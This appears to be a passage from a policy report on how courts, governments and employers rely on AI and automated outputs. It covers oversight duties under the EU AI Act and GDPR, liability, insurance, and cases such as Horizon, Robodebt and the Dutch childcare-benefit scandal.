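English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working correctly when it produced a record, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A 1984 statute had required prosecutors to prove this in criminal cases, but Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms. Without the presumption, a prosecutor might have to call an engineer to testify whenever a case involved an email or a till receipt.

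It also contributed to one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice. From 1999, the Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, of offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Defendants who blamed the computer needed evidence that it was unreliable, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of its faults.

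In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about the system's problems. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The presumption was not the only cause of the wrongful convictions, since proper disclosure would have given many defendants the evidence they needed to rebut it.

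A system that usually works correctly can still produce dangerous evidence. Suppose sub-postmasters steal money at 100 of 12,000 branches in one year. If the software detects all 100 thefts and wrongly shows a shortfall at 0.5% of the other branches, more than a third of the shortfalls it reports are false (about 60 of roughly 160).

In 2021, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Bev Littlewood, whose work on software failure rates was discussed earlier, recommended a two-stage procedure. A party relying on a computer would first disclose the computer's known faults and how the operator managed them. If that disclosure raised doubts, the party would have to prove the system was reliable. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. The ministry suggested concentrating on evidence that software generates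 and leaving out material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The call closed that April with the presumption still in force.

AI makes it harder to defend the presumption that a computer was in working order. An accounting system that reports a false shortfall has malfunctioned, but facial-recognition software that picks out the wrong person may be working as designed. A court that presumes the software was in working order still doesn't know how often the software is wrong on images like the one in the case.

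## What must governments and employers do before acting on AI outputs?

The sub-postmasters had trials, but someone whose benefits an agency stops, or whose job application an employer rejects, usually gets only a letter and has to find and challenge any mistake afterwards. Several governments have therefore set conditions that institutions must meet before they act on an AI system's outputs. European law divides these conditions between the *provider*, which makes the system, and the *deployer*, the institution that uses it.

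### What the maker and the user each have to do

The AI Act's two main groups of high-risk systems are uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits (Annex III), and products such as medical devices (Annex I). *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the provider's duties, which include managing risks, checking training data, documenting the system, explaining it to deployers and designing it for human oversight.

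The last of these duties is in Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
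- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

The provider builds some safeguards into the software and can specify others for the deployer to carry out. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate, although a false match may do the most damage in their work.

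The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell people when it uses a listed system to make or assist decisions about them, and employers must tell workers and their representatives before using one at work. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

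Suppose a city buys a system that scores applications for housing benefit. The supplier has to explain what a score of 40 means and give the caseworker a way to overrule it. The city has to make sure that she can overrule scores in practice. If her manager counts every override against her, she doesn't have the authority that Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires, even if the override button works.

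*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The provider can warn the caseworker about over-reliance, but it doesn't decide whether she gets 20 cases a day or 200. Article 26 requires the city to provide "necessary support", which could include enough time, but it doesn't mention workload.

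Compliance is also hard to verify. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that a regulator can see that an institution appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer can catch a bad output. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says firms often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Experiments have shown that competent reviewers often miss AI errors, yet neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

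The European Commission's *Recital 96* explains that public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers should also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. Most private employers don't have this duty.

An employer can also become a provider by accident. If its recruiters start using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, they give it a high-risk purpose, and the employer takes on a provider's duties. Under a 2026 amendment, the chatbot's original supplier must then give the employer its documentation, details of known failures and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, warn that such information gaps make it harder to prove compliance and to oversee the system.

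### The dates now in force

These duties were to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

| Systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
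| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

"Older" here means that the provider put the first unit of that model on the market before the relevant date. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to new employers for years without meeting the requirements. This gives the company a reason not to change the design, although few suppliers of products built on language models could avoid changes for long.

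The EU also softened a duty that already applied to all AI systems. Institutions originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to support its development, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The stricter requirement that competent people oversee high-risk systems remains, but will not apply until the dates above.

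### Decisions without a person

Employers and agencies in the EU can't simply wait until 2027, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It covers any software, whether or not it is AI. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
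- A law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the institution must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The leading case began when a German bank refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA to explain it, but the company gave her only general information and treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

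The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' main reason, which was that there would otherwise be a gap in people's legal protection. SCHUFA could call its score mere preparation, while the bank, which made the formal decision, might not be able to explain the score.

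The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who never invoke it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes. That protection matters because most rejected applicants don't know that software scored them.

Under the judgment, the same score from the same company can be a decision at one bank and not at another, depending on how much loan officers rely on it. If they give the score some weight but often lend to people with poor scores, it is only one piece of evidence.

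The European Commission has proposed moving away from this general ban, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft from the member states dropped the proposal. The member states agreed their position on the wider data-protection package on 21 October 2026. The next step is negotiations with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing ban applies in the meantime.

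### An employer with a cut-off score

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications and software scores each from 0 to 100. A recruiter looks for five seconds at each of the 1,500 applications that score below 60, which takes her about two hours in total. She keeps three of those applicants in consideration, and the employer rejects the rest.

Rejecting someone for a job is a decision about an individual, and the GDPR's preamble gives automated recruitment as an example of a practice with a significant effect. The dispute would be over whether the decision is *solely* automated. European data-protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer can't do that in five seconds, so the employer would probably be making 1,497 solely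 automated decisions.

Under *SCHUFA*, an outside company that supplies the scores may also be making automated decisions if the employer draws strongly on them. The employer rejects 99.8% of people below the cut-off, which is strong evidence that it does. The supplier would then need its own legal basis for those decisions.

A recruiter may agree with the software because the software is right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the recruiter is deferring to it. The employer could test this by removing the scores from 200 low-scoring applications and giving recruiters enough time to read them. If recruiters want to interview 20 of these applicants, or 10%, but select only 0.2% when they see the scores, they are mostly following the scores. If they want to interview hardly anyone, the software may be good at predicting their judgment. The employer would still need to show that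 their judgment is sound, and five seconds would still be too short for a proper review.

Spending three minutes on each of the 1,500 applications would take 75 hours. The employer might read only the 300 closest to the cut-off, which would take 15 hours, but the other 1,200 people would still receive solely automated rejections.

The employer could instead rely on an exception. The authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to produce a shortlist before offering anyone a contract. That is much harder to argue with 2,000 applications, since 75 hours is about two weeks' work for one person. Consent is also doubtful, because applicants may feel they can't refuse. Even if an exception applied, the employer would have to offer rejected applicants a real human review. If the employer breaks these rules, a regulator can order it to stop and fine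 it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

From December 2027, the AI Act will add its own requirements if the system is new or significantly changed. Bauer cites the Commission's draft guidelines, under which an employer can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer who can't in fact overturn its output.

### Rules for governments in the US and Canada

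The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the American rules for federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum and gave them a year to comply. The rules apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Like the *SCHUFA* test, this definition depends on how the output is used, and a system can be high-impact even if a person signs off on its decisions.

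Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and its answers place the system at one of four levels. The levels range from I, where any harm is brief and reversible, to IV, where it is irreversible.

| | US federal agencies | Canadian federal departments |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-impact AI | Any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even with simple rules |
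| Before use | Realistic testing, an impact assessment, an independent review within the agency, and training for operators | A published impact assessment, tests for bias, legal advice, and expert review from level II |
| Human role | Oversight suited to the risk, and a human review for people who object | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV |
| If the system falls short | The agency stops using it until it complies, unless it has a waiver | The department has to correct the problem, and the Treasury Board can impose consequences |

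The American rule on failure is stricter as written, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency has to report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The same official is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, which weakens this safeguard. In Canada, a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, so a department can't approve its own riskiest projects. But the department fills in the questionnaire that determines the level, and an answer that understates the risk could put a system at a lower one. The answers are published, so outsiders can at least dispute them.

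An American agency could let an AI system stop someone's disability payments over suspected fraud before a person reviewed the case, if testing and safeguards were good enough and the recipient could get a prompt human review afterward. A Canadian department would need a person to decide each case beforehand if it rated the harm as hard to reverse. Neither government sets a maximum error rate.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

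From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International found that the officials received no information about why an application had scored high.

One of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In 2020, the Dutch data-protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials might have objected if they could have seen the reasons for a score, but they couldn't interpret the output in the way Article 14 will require.

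The officials also checked the wrong thing, the completeness of a family's paperwork, and the authority often treated gaps as grounds for reclaiming everything. A family that had received €8,000 but couldn't prove it had paid €300 of its own share might have to repay all of it. The authority also labelled many parents as fraudsters and denied them ordinary repayment plans.

Under such a policy, choosing whom to check can do serious harm even if the checks are accurate. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 families, and 5% of the families in each group have a gap in their paperwork. If officials check 2% of the first group and 6% of the second, they will find about 10 families with gaps in the first and 30 in the second. Three times as many families in the second group will face ruin, even though that group is no less honest.

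The Dutch government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model was only one cause. Authorities were already recovering money harshly years before they introduced it, and investigators also treated all the customers of certain childminding agencies as suspects. For years, the courts upheld the demands for full repayment. Removing the model would therefore not have prevented the scandal, and families flagged by a more accurate model would still have faced the same process.

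### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple automation rather than advanced AI, so it is evidence about reliance and not about what AI systems can do. The welfare agency divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the system could calculate a debt.

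Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other half. While unemployed, she receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which in this simplified example would fall to zero if she earned A$1,000 in a fortnight. The system spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. It therefore calculates that she was entitled to no benefit and bills her for all 13 payments, or A$6,500, even though she owes nothing.

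The error is the claim that she earned the average every fortnight. The division is correct, so improving the software's arithmetic would not have fixed it.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such discrepancies, for instance by asking employers for pay records. The new scheme removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the records, the agency could use the average. The scheme relied on the people with the least access to the evidence to catch its errors, and some of them never received the letters.

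The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. Its 2023 report called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal.

Rules that apply only to AI might not cover another system like Robodebt, because the EU's AI Act and the American memorandum both exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Article 22 and Canada's directive would cover it. Under Article 22, a European agency would need a law that authorised the automated decisions and protected the people affected. Canada's directive would require a department to consult its lawyers at the start.

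But legal advice alone would not have been enough. Government lawyers in Australia had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way might not be lawful. The public didn't see that advice, and the scheme went ahead. The government did not concede in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019, after a recipient had sued.

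## Who answers when a relied-on output is wrong?

The Robodebt recipient had to sue the government because nobody can sue a computer program. Software has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose, so courts have to hold a person or an organisation responsible for its mistakes.

An institution that delegates a task to a tool keeps the duties that come with the task. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. In Utah, a 2025 law confirms that companies are liable for consumer-protection violations that involve AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

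### The maker, the institution and the reviewer

If a hospital's AI system recommends a drug that a patient is allergic to, a nurse approves it, and the drug injures the patient, more than one party may be liable.

| Who | Possible ground for liability | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The product was defective, or the maker designed or tested it carelessly | The system ignored allergies listed in the record |
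| Institution | It chose, tested or staffed the system carelessly, or its employee was negligent at work | The hospital gave the nurse 200 approvals an hour |
| Reviewer | The reviewer took less care than a competent colleague would have | The nurse had the allergy on screen and enough time to read it |

A contract between the maker and the institution can shift the cost, but often not by much. The opinion piece in American Banker warns that courts are placing liability on the organisation that uses the AI, while suppliers cap their own liability by contract at 12 months of fees. In the earlier example, where a software update misreads a clause in every loan contract and the bank loses $50 million, a bank that paid its supplier $400,000 a year could recover less than 1% of its loss. Institutions may also try to pass losses on to their customers. JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent to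 the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

### Utah's allocation

Utah settled much of this in advance for its prescription pilots. Each company must employ a licensed physician, whose name and licence appear on every prescription the AI renews. The state has waived only its own administrative rules, so patients can still sue for malpractice, and the companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. Before enrolling patients, a company must either buy malpractice insurance that explicitly covers risks from the AI or self-insure.

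These terms give an injured patient a professional to hold responsible and, in principle, someone able to pay. Self-insurance is the weaker option because a young company can pay only what it has.

The physician is in a more difficult position. If a pilot reaches its last phase, doctors will review only a small sample of renewals, but a physician's name will still be on all of them. The office explains that a physician approves each renewal either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. Physicians can reasonably be held responsible for a protocol if they can change it and can stop the system when it fails. If they could do neither, they would only be letting the company use their licences.

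### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps during a partial meltdown because they thought the system had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading, but newspapers blamed human error.

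In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They could have recovered from the stall that followed, but two of the three had flown mainly highly automated aircraft, and the controls didn't show either pilot what the other was doing. All 228 people on board died. The autopilot had worked correctly by the standards of its certification, so the failure could only be attributed to the pilots.

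Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system switched off the car's built-in automatic braking whenever it was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The safety driver, who may have been watching a video, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

Elish doesn't deny that the people in these cases made mistakes, but she argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to their control. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how often this happens, and she is writing about public blame rather than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Blame fell on the manufacturer because the operators couldn't see the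 fault and investigators had months to find it before the story became public.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who takes the blame for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. Some doctors already expect to be blamed in this way. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that a psychiatrist who trusted a machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide.

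### Does a named person check more carefully?

The best argument for naming a responsible person is that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

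But the incentive works only on errors that the person can find. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer effort that she values at $6, the system is wrong 2% of the time, and she catches 60% of the errors if she looks. If the bank fines her P dollars for each error she misses, checking is worth her while when

2% × 60% × P > $6, so P > $500.

If the errors are omissions and she catches only 5% of them, the fine has to exceed $6,000. If she can't catch them at all, no fine will make her check, and it makes sense for her to refuse the job or redo the work herself. A large fine for missed errors may also lead her to reject correct outputs to be safe.

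It is therefore fair to hold a reviewer responsible only for errors she had the information and authority to prevent. Any effective reviewer needs time and the freedom to override the system. To be fairly held responsible, she also needs to see the original evidence, know which kinds of error the system makes, and be able to have it stopped if it keeps failing. If the bank gives her 15 seconds per contract, the manager who set that pace should answer for what she misses. The American Banker piece calls for every bank to be able to name the individual accountable for each AI agent. That makes most sense if the individual is senior enough to change the workload or withdraw the agent.

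A fair inquiry must also establish what the reviewer saw. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that investigators should rely on records the system captures at the time, not on the AI agent's explanation. It also recommends strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm whether or not anyone proves it was careless, so that the firm can't use the agent's autonomy as an excuse.

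Promising compensation if its human oversight fails also gives the institution an incentive. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that clients, like regulators, can't otherwise tell real oversight from nominal oversight. The promised amount has to account for failures that the client can't prove. If a failure costs a client $100,000 and the client could prove it only half the time, the institution would have to promise $200,000 to cover the average loss. American courts may refuse to enforce a promise that far exceeds the loss, because they treat it as a penalty. English courts are more flexible.

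### The Minab school strike

The most serious recent dispute over formal human control concerns an American strike that hit an elementary school in the town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

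Officials involved in the Pentagon's review of a strike on an Iranian school told Bloomberg that the causes included flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, had recommended the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

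Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision in this case.

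Even if a person approved the strike, they may have been looking at the same outdated images the software used. The public still does not know what the person saw, how long they had to decide, or whether the school became a target because of an AI error or an old database entry.

### Liable for following, liable for refusing

In ordinary negligence cases, the main question is whether a professional acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one.

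Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested whether following or rejecting an AI system's advice looks worse after a patient is harmed. In 2023 and 2024, 1,202 American adults, 248 German physicians and 1,358 German adults each read one of four versions of a story about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. The doctor gave either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the hospital's AI system had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

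| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| German physicians | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| German adults | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

For the same treatment and harm, American adults judged the doctor about 0.4 points more favourably when the AI had agreed. Among German physicians the difference was clear only for the nonstandard dose, and among German adults only for the standard one. The German physicians' judgments matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American juries are made up of lay people.

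The experiment used one invented case and collected ratings rather than verdicts. But it suggests that a doctor who worries about being sued has a reason to agree with the AI, whether or not the AI is right. This incentive conflicts with the doctor's job of catching the AI's errors. A doctor can reduce the risk by recording a medical reason for accepting or rejecting the advice, as *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends.

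Real cases are only beginning to appear. The same review cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

### Could professionals acquire a duty to use AI?

*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that failing to use medical AI is not yet negligent, because its use is not yet customary. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that failing to use a tool could become negligent once the tool is accurate enough that it would have prevented the error.

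Custom has never been a complete defence. In 1932, the American judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most of the industry did without them. In a later case, he put the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the loss.

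Such a duty could plausibly begin with breast screening. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading. If it cost an extra $5 per woman, each additional cancer found would cost about $3,600. Even if only one in ten of those findings made a real difference to the patient, each one that did would cost about $36,000, which is small compared with the harm of an advanced cancer. But the trial has not shown that AI support saves lives. Any duty would fall mainly on the screening service, since a radiologist can't install the system alone.

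The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 accepts that lawyers may eventually have to use generative AI to do some tasks competently. Courts can press them to use it sooner through fees. In a 2018 case, an Ontario judge cut the legal costs that one side could recover and remarked that AI would have significantly reduced its lawyers' preparation time. No court appears to have gone as far as holding a lawyer negligent for working without AI yet.

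### Europe's new product rules

In the EU, makers take on a larger share of responsibility this month. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to put it into national law. It treats software as a product, and its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*.

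An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It isn't defective merely because a better product exists, so an AI system doesn't become defective just because its successor makes fewer errors.

Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

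The directive also limits how far a maker can shift liability to the reviewer. If a defective system recommends the wrong drug and a nurse fails to notice, the maker still owes the patient full compensation, though national law may allow it to recover some of the money from others. The maker can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

The main gap is that only some kinds of harm are covered. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data files. Borrowers wrongly refused a loan, applicants wrongly rejected for a job and customers whose money an AI agent wasted generally have to rely on other laws.

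The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants in fault-based lawsuits, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Wilson, Swana and colleagues note in *Humanwashing* (2026) that it excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act is enough. The reply is weak for now, because the Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, a duty to supervise a system won't necessarily lead to compensation for someone the system has harmed.

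### What insurers will cover

Holding a party liable does little for a victim if that party can't pay. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no replacement cover from state-licensed ("admitted") insurers. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions have since spread to policies that cover professional errors, and that many clients haven't checked theirs. Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover into their policies explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

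Shared faults give insurers a good reason for caution. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million AI claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect to pay $10 million and will rarely pay more than about $17 million. If all the hospitals use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

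An insurer can impose conditions that no regulator has imposed. It might require a hospital to keep logs, test each new version or have a clinician approve certain outputs, and refuse to pay if the hospital did not. Excluding AI losses from a policy can work almost like a ban for an institution that can't afford to bear those losses itself. Under Utah's terms, a company that can neither buy AI cover nor insure itself can't enrol patients, however accurate its system is.

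## Can reliance be wrong even when the output is accurate?

A company that can't enrol patients because it lacks insurance might reply that this will harm patients if its system would make fewer mistakes than their doctors. This reply assumes the *outcome view*, which holds that an institution should use whichever procedure gives the best results, whether or not anyone can explain how it works. If a hospital's doctors miss 30 serious illnesses in every 10,000 patients and a well-tested system would miss 20, keeping the system out leaves ten more people undiagnosed, and the doctors' ability to explain their reasoning does little to help them.

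The philosopher Alex John London defends this view for medicine, in an argument that Buijsman (2026) sets out and then criticises in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Doctors have always used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because they thought taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later showed that smaller operations worked as well. London concludes that where doctors understand little about causes, they should prefer the more accurate system to the more explainable one, provided somebody has tested it on the task.

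Critics often cite a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as low risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and most survived. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home could have killed some of these patients. Researchers noticed the danger by reading the rules of a simpler model trained on the same data. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who got the usual care, that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision, and that a test of that decision should have exposed the problem. This is right in principle, but someone has to think of running the test, and reading the rules is an easy way to find out which tests to run.

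### Reasons that a public body can defend

Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies that use AI still have to defend the reasoning behind their decisions, and that AI sometimes makes this harder. The Dutch officials who checked childcare-benefit claims without knowing why a family had scored high could not defend their reasoning.

A system's error rate does not give the reason for a decision in a particular case, and it cannot replace one. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims because an AI system rejected them, and 99% of those rejections are correct. The agency could truthfully cite that figure in every refusal letter, including the 100 that are wrong, so the figure would not help a claimant or a court find the mistakes.

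American courts apply a strict version of this duty. An agency can't save a regulation with justifications it thought of afterwards, as *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2025) explains. *Local 814, International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. National Labor Relations Board* interprets the rule as restricting who gives the reasons, not when. An agency may expand on its reasoning later, but judges may uphold its action only on a rationale from the proper decision-makers. By that logic, reasons written by a language model would presumably count only if the responsible official had considered and adopted them.

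Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, ask what entitles the people who control an automated system to make its decisions, and argue that other writers often confuse this with whether the public accepts them. Accuracy alone doesn't give them that authority, just as a neighbour who could calculate your tax bill perfectly would still have no right to collect it.

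Defenders of the outcome view reply that the reasons people give are often inaccurate accounts put together after the decision. A judge may cite a defendant's record when she was really swayed by his manner in court. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* calls the demands on American agencies "highly artificial" and blames them for impenetrable explanations that waste everyone's time. It would let agencies defend their rules with later justifications, as long as these used information that was open to public scrutiny during the rulemaking.

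An official's written reasons are useful even when they don't describe how she reached her decision. If she writes that she refused a claim because the claimant's savings were over the limit, the claimant can check the savings, and the next person with the same savings can demand the same treatment. Reasons drafted by an AI system could be useful in the same way, if the official can defend them.

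A language model can draft a persuasive case for either decision. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) addresses the problem of chatbots that can simulate reasoning, and *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) predicts that agencies whose incentives stay the same will produce better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. An agency could test for this by having the model argue for both outcomes in a sample of cases. It would then show both arguments to officials who don't know which outcome the model had recommended. If the officials find them equally convincing, the model's reasons don't support one outcome over the other.

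### Contesting a decision and planning around it

*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage from Plato that compares two doctors. One simply treats the patient, while the other first persuades him to cooperate. Plato's character Cleinias thinks the second is far better. Part of the advantage is practical, since a willing patient is more likely to take the medicine. But many people would want the second doctor even if both cured them equally often, because he treats them as people with a say in their care.

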